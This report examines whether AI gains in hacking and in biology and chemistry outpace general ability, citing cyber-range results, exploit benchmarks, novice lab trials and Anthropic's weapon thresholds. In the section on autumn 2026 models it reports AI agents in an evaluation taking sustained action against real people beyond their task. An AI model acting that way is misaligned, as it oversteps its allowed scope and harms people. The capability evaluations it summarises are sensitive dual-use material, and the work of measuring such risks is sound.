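Anthropic launched Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI funded a similar programme. If spending on the search rose 3.6-fold, the number of flaws found could have risen by 262% without any improvement in the models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much spending rose.

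There is some evidence that older models could have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this is limited evidence that those models could have found the flaws themselves.

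Curl, a widely used software library for transferring data, was a more demanding test because it is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was noticeably better than the earlier tools at finding problems.

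Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at discovery. But curl has been through so many searches that it may have few flaws left, in which case even a much better model would find little. The result shows that Mythos Preview added little to earlier searches of curl, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would add on code that nobody had searched so thoroughly.

Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on a par with elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Neither company was neutral, because both had free access through Project Glasswing.

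Anthropic's internal tests suggest a moderate gain. One test requires models to find flaws and then exploit them, with a crash counting as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, a less capable model from May. The odds of causing a crash were about twice as high for Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview made vulnerability discovery more useful. The curl and Cloudflare teams both noted how few false alarms it raised. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploitation, since a model that can build a working exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Defenders then spend less time checking reports, so they can fix more flaws with the same staff even if the model finds no more of them.

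### Test networks without defenders

An intruder usually has to combine many steps, such as moving from one computer to another and collecting passwords. To test whether AI models can do this, the AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps.

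The April version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a harder network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. By July the strongest closed models succeeded on The Last Ones six or seven times in ten, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

Complete successes can make progress look more sudden than it is. Opus 4.6 never completed The Last Ones, but its best attempt reached step 28. If a model has to get 32 steps right in a row, and its chance of success is the same at each, then

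chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)^32

A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time finishes about 19% of its attempts. If that rises to 98%, it finishes about 52%. In real attempts a model can retry a failed step, but a small improvement in reliability can still turn an attack that rarely works into one that often does. Claim (c), in which a hazardous ability crosses an important level without any unusual acceleration, fits tasks of this kind.

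The test networks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model starts with access to the network, the builders plant weaknesses for it to find, and there are no security staff to notice and remove an intruder. The networks also lack many of the defensive tools that companies use, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that makes thousands of noisy attempts can therefore do well in these tests and still fail against a company that monitors its network.

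Results on the networks therefore support the conclusion that models can attack small, badly defended organisations once they are inside. They can't show how models would do against a well-defended one. The lack of defenders matters less when comparing models with each other, since all of them benefit equally. Even then, the results might overstate progress if newer models succeed mainly through persistence that a defender would notice.

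### Novices and agents

What an unskilled person can do with AI's help matters as much as what a model can do alone. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares two rounds of tests at RAND, an American research organisation. In the earlier round, novices and people with technical training attempted capture-the-flag exercises with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. They had eight hours for the harder exercises but almost never solved them. Overall, AI help made no statistically significant difference to the results.

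The researchers later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a programming agent running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. An agent can run commands on a computer and respond to the results, whereas a chatbot can only tell a person what to try. Claude Code solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when a process stalled.

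Between the rounds, the models improved, and an agent took over the work from a person using a chatbot. The models' general ability rose only modestly. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored about five points more than GPT-5, the top model of August 2025, a gain that takes roughly four months at the usual rate. The switch from advising a person to doing the work probably accounts for a large part of the improvement in results.

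No novices took part in the later round either. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the exercises, which is plausible given how little the researchers contributed. At least one attempt didn't start from scratch, because the AI model used progress that a different model had left on the target. Like the institute's simulated networks, the exercises had no active defenders, and the researchers argue that future tests need them.

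### The models of autumn 2026

During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations in the summer, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute, which reported the incident in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls. By the beginning of October it could resume most of those tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

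Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network so far. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders left no deliberate route in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. The institute tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

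Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. A technical fault cut short another GPT-6 Astra run. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had not previously seen models do what it called original security research on its networks, forming and testing ideas and building their own tools.

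The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time. But a configuration mistake made the test easier by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than planned. Zero Energy also had automated defences but no security staff watching, so the result can't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, responded to the progress with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

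The change from no successes with July's model to 23 out of 23 with the autumn's is not necessarily further evidence that hacking is pulling ahead of other abilities, because ordinary progress could have the same effect on a single pass-or-fail test. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a rather weak point of comparison. It scored about two points below the trend for its release date on Epoch AI's general index, and the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

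As of December 2026, the 4.7-month doubling time is out of date for the strongest models. The task suite that produced it can't give a reliable new estimate, because its longest tasks are now too short to measure those models. According to Thesis9, the institute repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. The institute also plans to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, and to test breaking in from outside separately from moving around once inside.

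## What the measurements show for biology and chemistry

Researchers have measured how well models answer expert questions in biology, how well they work with biological data on a computer, and how much they help people succeed at laboratory work. By 2025 models were beating experts on the questions, and by 2026 they matched strong specialists on some computer tasks. But in the largest public laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it.

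### Answering expert questions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private tests, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. People with PhDs or comparable professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models with those experts. In biology, models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022. A model first passed them at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored 60% above them. These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so 60% above a baseline of 38% means a score of about 61%.

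Breadth probably explains part of this advantage. A biologist who knows one field well may do badly on questions about others, while a model has been trained on text about all of them. But breadth can't explain the results of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties in early 2025.

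Later models have done better still. The experts averaged 22% on this test, while Anthropic reports 47% for Opus 4.8, 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5.

The gap between 22% and 59% looks enormous, partly because of how the test works. Each question lists several statements, and the answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 75% of the time. If the judgements are independent, then

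chance of a fully correct answer = 0.75^5 ≈ 24%

Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets 59% of the questions right. So a moderate difference in reliability could produce a gap about as large as the one between the experts and Opus 5.

AISI also tested troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment went wrong. A model first beat the experts at this in mid-2024. By late 2025 every frontier model tested did so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, whose baseline in biology was 44%. Models did not outperform experts on questions that included photographs, for example of laboratory equipment, until mid-2025.

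Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to real laboratory work. AISI uses AI judges to score protocols out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. AISI also checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024.

They also helped people without a scientific background. Non-experts who used AI to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The resulting gain in success rate depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group did, the success rate with AI would be 34%, and if 30% did, it would be 67%.

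### Working with biological data

In 2025, AISI found that models could retrieve the genetic data for a design task from online databases but struggled to put a complete design together. In July 2026, Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 showed much stronger performance on computational work. Anthropic ran the tests on several versions of the model, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score for each test, so the results estimate the most the model can do.

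Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on one test. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment, but no description of what the experiment measured. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people who work in machine learning and biology, from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American job market. They had two to three hours, compared with two for the models.

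On each part of the task, Opus 5's average performance was better than that of at least three-quarters of the people. It was about level with Mythos 5 at designing sequences and slightly ahead at predicting scores. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the models can't have been reproducing answers from their training data.

In another test, the model has to predict which altered versions of a virus's outer shell will still assemble properly. The virus is harmless, and gene therapists use it to carry DNA into cells. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 and matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of the test. Using only its own knowledge, it also outperformed a basic application of a specialised protein model.

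Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On a DNA design test, Opus 5 stayed below the company's lowest level of concern, as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had.

Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests, but an early version of it did worse on a longer project. Anthropic asked each model to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. The early version of Opus 5 was run twice. In one run, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing. It got stuck checking its own work both times.

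This is weak evidence of how large the difference is, because it comes from only three runs and an early version of the model. But it does suggest that short, well-defined tests can miss weaknesses that matter in real research, where someone has to decide what to try next and when to stop checking. Anthropic gave these weaknesses considerable weight when it judged Opus 5 less dangerous than Mythos 5, even though their test scores were similar.

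### Helping novices in a laboratory

A model can know more than an expert and still be little help to someone who can't act on its advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how much models helped people with little laboratory experience. The 153 participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

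The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled parts of producing a virus. Participants had safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
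| Kept cells alive and growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells alive and growing, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial's main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to show that AI has no effect. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by more than two and a half, or anything in between.

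The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

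Most secondary results favoured the AI group. The difference in success at keeping cells alive narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended regularly (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group got that far.

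Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The results as a whole still best support a modest benefit.

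The participants' records help explain why the benefit was not larger. AI gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a task that required analysing DNA sequences it often got the sequences and materials wrong, and a novice would struggle to notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident that AI was helping, while the people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

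The newest models available in the trial were GPT-5, which arrived with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1, in the final week. The results therefore can't show how much a novice would gain from Opus 5, any of the Mythos models or GPT-6 Astra. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

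### Studies that found an effect

Models of the same generation helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

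The study was fairly small. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Some participants already had experience testing AI models. The comparison with experts is also loose, because the experts worked separately and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the main effect is large, and even the lower end of its interval is well above one.

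The obvious reason AI helped so much more here than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory is that laboratory work requires practised manual skill. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that novices also fail to make full use of the models, even when there is no physical work to do. In their study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, presumably because the novices asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers. People may make better use of the models as they get used to working with AI.

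There is some other evidence that AI helps in laboratories, but it is hard to interpret. AISI reports that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model to consult, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It hasn't published success rates or a comparison with people who had no AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the people without AI kept cells alive and growing. Without that comparison group, the AI group's success rate would have looked like much stronger evidence that AI helped.

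Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells. Even a clear link wouldn't have been good evidence that AI helped, because the most motivated people may both use AI more and work harder in the laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices in Anthropic's earlier uplift trials did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 4, and that this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. But earlier trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants, and Anthropic's tested planning without any laboratory work.

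In hacking, results improved dramatically once AI agents did the work instead of people using chatbots. Agents can also take over biological work done on a computer, but most laboratory work still needs a person at the bench. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review of AI in biology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, called the gap between computational ability and laboratory work a significant constraint. Better models could narrow the gap by giving clearer advice, as could laboratory equipment that a model can operate.

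### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide how dangerous a model is without waiting for better trials. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2:

- **CB-1, known weapons:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it to cause catastrophic harm.
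- **CB-2, novel weapons:** the model could replace the rare experts whose knowledge is the main barrier to developing a new weapon. A well-funded team could then do without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds differ in both the kind of weapon and who receives the help. Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence about CB-1 because its participants were novices. It provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns teams that already have money and skilled staff.

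Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, and began doing so as a precaution before it was sure that they had. It has judged every model so far to be below CB-2, but with less confidence than it once had. In June 2026, it described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the case of Mythos 5, and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it held its judgment of the later Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

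In September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and chemistry and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Anthropic most recently assessed Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026, and again decided that the model was below CB-2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence for the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card.

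Anthropic asked teams to use the model on two demanding research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the virus problem and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth problem said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.

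But no report on the bacterial viruses has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, with this model or earlier ones. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Graders and participants estimated the time savings, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working without the model. Even if their estimates are right, the model greatly speeds up expert work without supplying the expert's judgement, which is what CB-2 is mainly about.

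Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the threshold but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have put it above. He also doubts that these methods would catch a sudden change in advance. The first objection is hard to answer because CB-2 describes a situation in the world, and no test score corresponds to it. The decision therefore depends on how Anthropic weighs scores, expert opinions and observed failures. The definition can also change. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to the novel-weapons threshold among the changes since the previous report.

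Like OpenAI's "Critical" designation for Astra, these judgements can't settle whether capability gains are concentrated in hazardous domains. Anthropic's growing uncertainty suggests only that its models are getting closer to CB-2.

### Chemistry

Both of Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical weapons, but almost all the published evidence behind its judgements is about biology, including all five hazard tests in the Opus 5 system card. Anthropic ran no dedicated tests of whether the model could help experts with chemical weapons, and relied on monitoring and on filters that block the most serious requests. There appears to be no published laboratory trial in chemistry comparable to Hong and colleagues'.

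AISI's question tests are the main exception. Models outscored both chemists and biologists on them, though AISI describes chemistry as still catching up with biology. Some of that lag may arise because AISI presents the models' scores relative to those of the experts, who did better in chemistry (48%) than in biology (38%). A model that scored 60% on both tests would be 58% above the biologists but only 25% above the chemists. Working out how much of the lag is real would require the models' actual scores.

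For troubleshooting, the human baseline was lower in chemistry (38%) than in biology (44%), so a comparison based on those questions would lean in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues found that knowledge related to chemical weapons closely followed general ability, which adds some support for parallel growth, but they tested models from 2024 or earlier. None of this evidence shows whether AI helps anyone carry out chemical work, so a conclusion about chemistry has to rest on question tests or on an analogy with biology.

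### Concentration or parallel growth?

One rough way to check whether capability gains are concentrated in biology is to compare how fast the odds of a correct answer grew on AISI's biology questions with how fast they grew on GPQA, an ordinary science benchmark.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI biology questions, 2022 to 2025 | 23% | 61% | 5-fold |
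| GPQA, late 2023 to late 2025 | 39% | 92% | 18-fold |

If anything, scores rose faster on the ordinary benchmark. But the two tests may differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, which affects how fast the odds of a correct answer grow. Models may also have trained on some of GPQA's questions, which are public, while AISI keeps its questions private. AISI's biology questions are also mostly about ordinary biology. They test knowledge that a dangerous project would draw on, but one could reasonably count them as another general science benchmark.

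The results for Opus 5 allow a more direct comparison because they cover the same models in both biology and hacking. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 47% to 59%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.6. On ExploitBench, the share of exploitation steps that the model completed rose from 40% to 70%, which multiplies the odds of completing a step by 3.5. The same gain in general ability lay behind both changes, so exploitation appears to have responded more strongly to it. The two tests may again differ in how sharply they separate models, which would explain some of the difference.

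Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's version of the general capability index, a difference well within the margin of error. Their scores on the short biology tests were also close, but Opus 5 was far behind at exploiting software. For these two models, general ability predicted the biology scores well and the exploitation scores badly. The exception in biology was the protein-design project, where Opus 5 was also behind.

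The available data are consistent with claim (a), parallel growth in biology, and show no sign of an excess like Mythos Preview's in hacking. But they are too limited to rule out a modest excess. The laboratory evidence can't settle the question, because Hong and colleagues' single trial, run over one summer, can't show a growth rate.

The results of the question tests fit well with claim (c), that a hazardous ability crosses an important level early without growing unusually fast. Models overtook the experts while still getting many questions wrong, because the experts' scores were low. Headlines about AI outperforming virologists are therefore compatible with an ordinary rate of improvement.

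A better test of concentration would give several generations of models two sets of biology questions that human experts find equally hard, one ordinary and one about hazardous work. If scores on the hazardous set kept rising faster, that would be evidence of concentration within biology. Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would instead test whether the help people get in a laboratory is growing along with the scores.

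## How general skill carries over to hazardous tasks

Biology scores have mostly risen along with general ability, and so did hacking scores until April 2026. The simplest explanation is that skills transfer from ordinary training. If ordinary programming and data analysis use the same skills as breaking into software or planning an experiment, training on them will make a model more dangerous even if its developer excludes every dangerous task.

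### What repair and attack have in common

Suppose a program crashes whenever it opens certain files. To fix it, a programmer reads the code, guesses where the mistake is and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, the programmer records more of what the program is doing and guesses again. Writing the fix comes last and is often the quickest part.

Looking for a security flaw involves much the same steps as ordinary debugging. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers put Claude Mythos Preview on an isolated computer with a program and a short request to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, formed ideas about possible flaws, and checked them by running the program and using ordinary debugging tools. It then either wrote a report or concluded that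 there was nothing to find.

Software exploitation depends on reading unfamiliar code, planning, using tools and recovering when an idea is wrong. It also takes judgement about which problems matter, as does sorting bug reports on any software team. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them.

Fixing a bug and exploiting it both require finding its cause, but the next step takes different skills. A programmer changes a few lines, while an attacker needs detailed knowledge of how software behaves when it malfunctions, which most programmers never need. Skill at ordinary programming should therefore help more with finding vulnerabilities than with developing exploits. It should still help somewhat with exploits, because an exploit is a program that someone has to write, test and debug.

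### What carries over to biology

Much of the desk work in biology is recalling facts, reading papers and analysing data, all of which a model also does for ordinary users. Analysing genetic data, for instance, is largely programming and statistics.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on all of the company's life-science tests. Its score rose by 10.2 percentage points on working out a molecule's structure from instrument readings, and by 7.7 points on predicting how changes to a protein affect what it does. The molecule score is one of the few published chemistry results, but the test only involves interpreting data, so it doesn't show whether the model could help anyone make the molecule.

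What general training can't supply is hands-on practice, which probably limited how much AI helped the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

Slow feedback is another obstacle. Cells take days to grow, and a dead culture may give no clue which step killed it, whereas a program runs in seconds and usually produces an error message when it fails. A model that has learned to recover from errors in code will therefore have few chances to use that skill in a laboratory. Opus 5 still has important limitations on long research projects it has to run by itself, and Anthropic expects the most serious biological risk to come from such projects.

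Biology is also a poor domain for testing transfer. Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, but it doesn't say the same about biology tasks in its announcement. The model's better science scores may come from training on science rather than from transfer.

### Why steady gains can look sudden

Transfer should be gradual, yet new hazardous abilities often seem to arrive all at once. Part of the reason is that small gains in reliability multiply over many steps, as they do on The Last Ones. A rise from 90% to 98% at each of its 32 steps lifts the chance of finishing from about 3% to 52%, assuming that the steps are equally hard and independent of each other. On a short task the same rise makes much less difference:

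| Success at each step | 4 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 81% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 92% | 52% | 13% |
| 99% | 96% | 72% | 37% |

The number of steps that a model can get through half the time is roughly

steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ failure rate per step

so halving the failure rate doubles the length of task that the model can manage. At a 10% failure rate it is about 7 steps, and at 2% it is about 34.

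Differences in the number of steps per task can distort comparisons between hacking and other fields. Converting scores to log-odds corrects for their compression near 0% and 100%, but not for the number of steps. When per-step success rises from 90% to 98%, the odds of finishing a four-step task rise about 6-fold, while those for a 32-step task rise about 31-fold. An evaluator who compared a short programming test with a long hacking test would conclude that hacking had improved much faster, even though the model had improved equally at every step of both.

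Long harmless tasks show the same pattern. In Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5, an engineer at a trading firm says the model built a data feed for a new exchange in one session, a task earlier models couldn't complete even with extensive plans from the engineer. Anthropic chose this story for a product launch, so it is weak evidence of how good the model is, but it illustrates the pattern.

The independence assumption is a strong one, and success rates on real tasks can be higher or lower than it predicts. Suppose a model that succeeds at 90% of steps learns to notice a failure and try once more, with the same chance of success. It now fails at only 1% of steps, and its chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%, though its success rate on a single attempt hasn't changed. Recovering from errors is a general skill, so ordinary training could have this effect on an attack. UK AISI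 found that Mythos Preview's performance on the test networks was still rising when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and one reason may be that retries use tokens.

But retrying doesn't help when a model can't do one of the steps. The institute's network Doing Life, which resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defences, seems to contain such a step. According to the institute's findings in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, no model had got past step 21 of 23, although Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model. If failures were spread evenly across the steps, a model that kept reaching step 21 would sometimes have finished. On a task with one hard step, the success rate can jump when a model masters that step, and the multiplication above doesn't apply.

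### Opus 5 as a test of transfer

The best public test of transfer compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that it intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks, so practice on such tasks shouldn't explain the difference between them. Mythos 5 is a useful third model because its general ability is almost the same as Opus 5's. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports these results, all with the safeguards switched off:

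| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw and caused at least a crash | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| ExploitBench: steps completed towards full control | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| Firefox 147: built a complete working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: completed a multi-stage attack | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is an internal Anthropic test with about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets no hint about what is wrong with the program. The Firefox test covers flaws that Mozilla has since fixed and leaves out some of the browser's main protections. Anthropic also used nine challenges from the company Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which has scenarios that include simulated employees and security monitoring.

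Anthropic's cards differ on one number in the table, Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 give 38.5%, while those for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 give 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone probably swapped successes and failures. The higher figure is more plausible because Sonnet 5 scored 54.5%, and its card describes it as slightly less capable than Opus 4.8. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 is 18 points using the higher figure and 41 using the lower one, but its own score is level with Mythos 5's either way.

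So a model with no deliberate cyber training matched one of the strongest hacking models of its day at finding vulnerabilities. But there may be a difference that the test can't measure. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all scored between 76% and 80%, and if the remaining targets are nearly impossible under the test's conditions, a better model could score only slightly higher.

Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. This is less convincing, because the model is given the crashes and only has to exploit them. The test does clearly show where the models get stuck. Anthropic gives half marks for gaining partial control of the program, which is well short of a working exploit.

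| Firefox 147, 250 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained at least partial control | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Built a complete exploit | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Share of partial successes that became complete | 13% | 60% | 98% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were almost equally good at getting partway through a task, and nearly all of the difference between them was in their ability to finish. The gap was similar on OSS-Fuzz, where Mythos 5 gained full control of 13 targets, Opus 5 of 4, and Opus 4.8 of none.

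Opus 5 was much better at exploitation than Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had kept it away from cyber tasks. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 gained full control in 2 of 410 attempts and Opus 5 in 99, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. By late July, Opus 5 also roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test, completing an average of 10.1 of the 16 steps against 9.9. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. Opus 5 did not match it on the Firefox test, where Mythos Preview succeeded 70.8% of the time.

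On the AI Security Institute's networks, an early version of Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5. It completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5, a difference that could easily be luck. On Doing Life, it got one step further than any previous model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an intruder probably needs patience and planning more than skill at writing new exploits. One would expect patience and planning to carry over from ordinary work.

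CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well. It also tests planning over many stages, and Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it. The benchmark's nine challenges are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that some kinds of planning may transfer less well than others.

### What else differed between the models

Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with other models was between finished products, not a controlled experiment. A controlled experiment would require training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one received the ordinary programming practice, and then comparing them on security tests. The products Anthropic compared differ in many ways, most of which it hasn't made public. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's number of weights, architecture, and training data and methods among the details the company has not disclosed.

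Size could explain some of Mythos 5's lead. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5. This suggests that Mythos 5 is larger than Opus 5, though prices also reflect business decisions. A larger model may retain more of the obscure technical detail that exploits depend on, without doing much better on general tests. If so, Mythos 5 could be ahead at exploitation without any extra security training.

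The Opus line soon overcame whatever had held Opus 5 back on cyber tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, published in early September, reports that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of these tests. By the end of the month, Opus 5.5 had caught up with Mythos 5.1.

The starting point may also have been artificially low. According to ITPro, Anthropic tried during training to reduce the cyber ability of Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 inherited some of that reduction and Opus 5 did not, part of the apparent transfer is Opus 5 regaining an ability that Anthropic had suppressed. Progress from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was uneven. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, complete Firefox exploits rose from 1.2% of attempts to 8.8%, but the two models were roughly equal on OSS-Fuzz.

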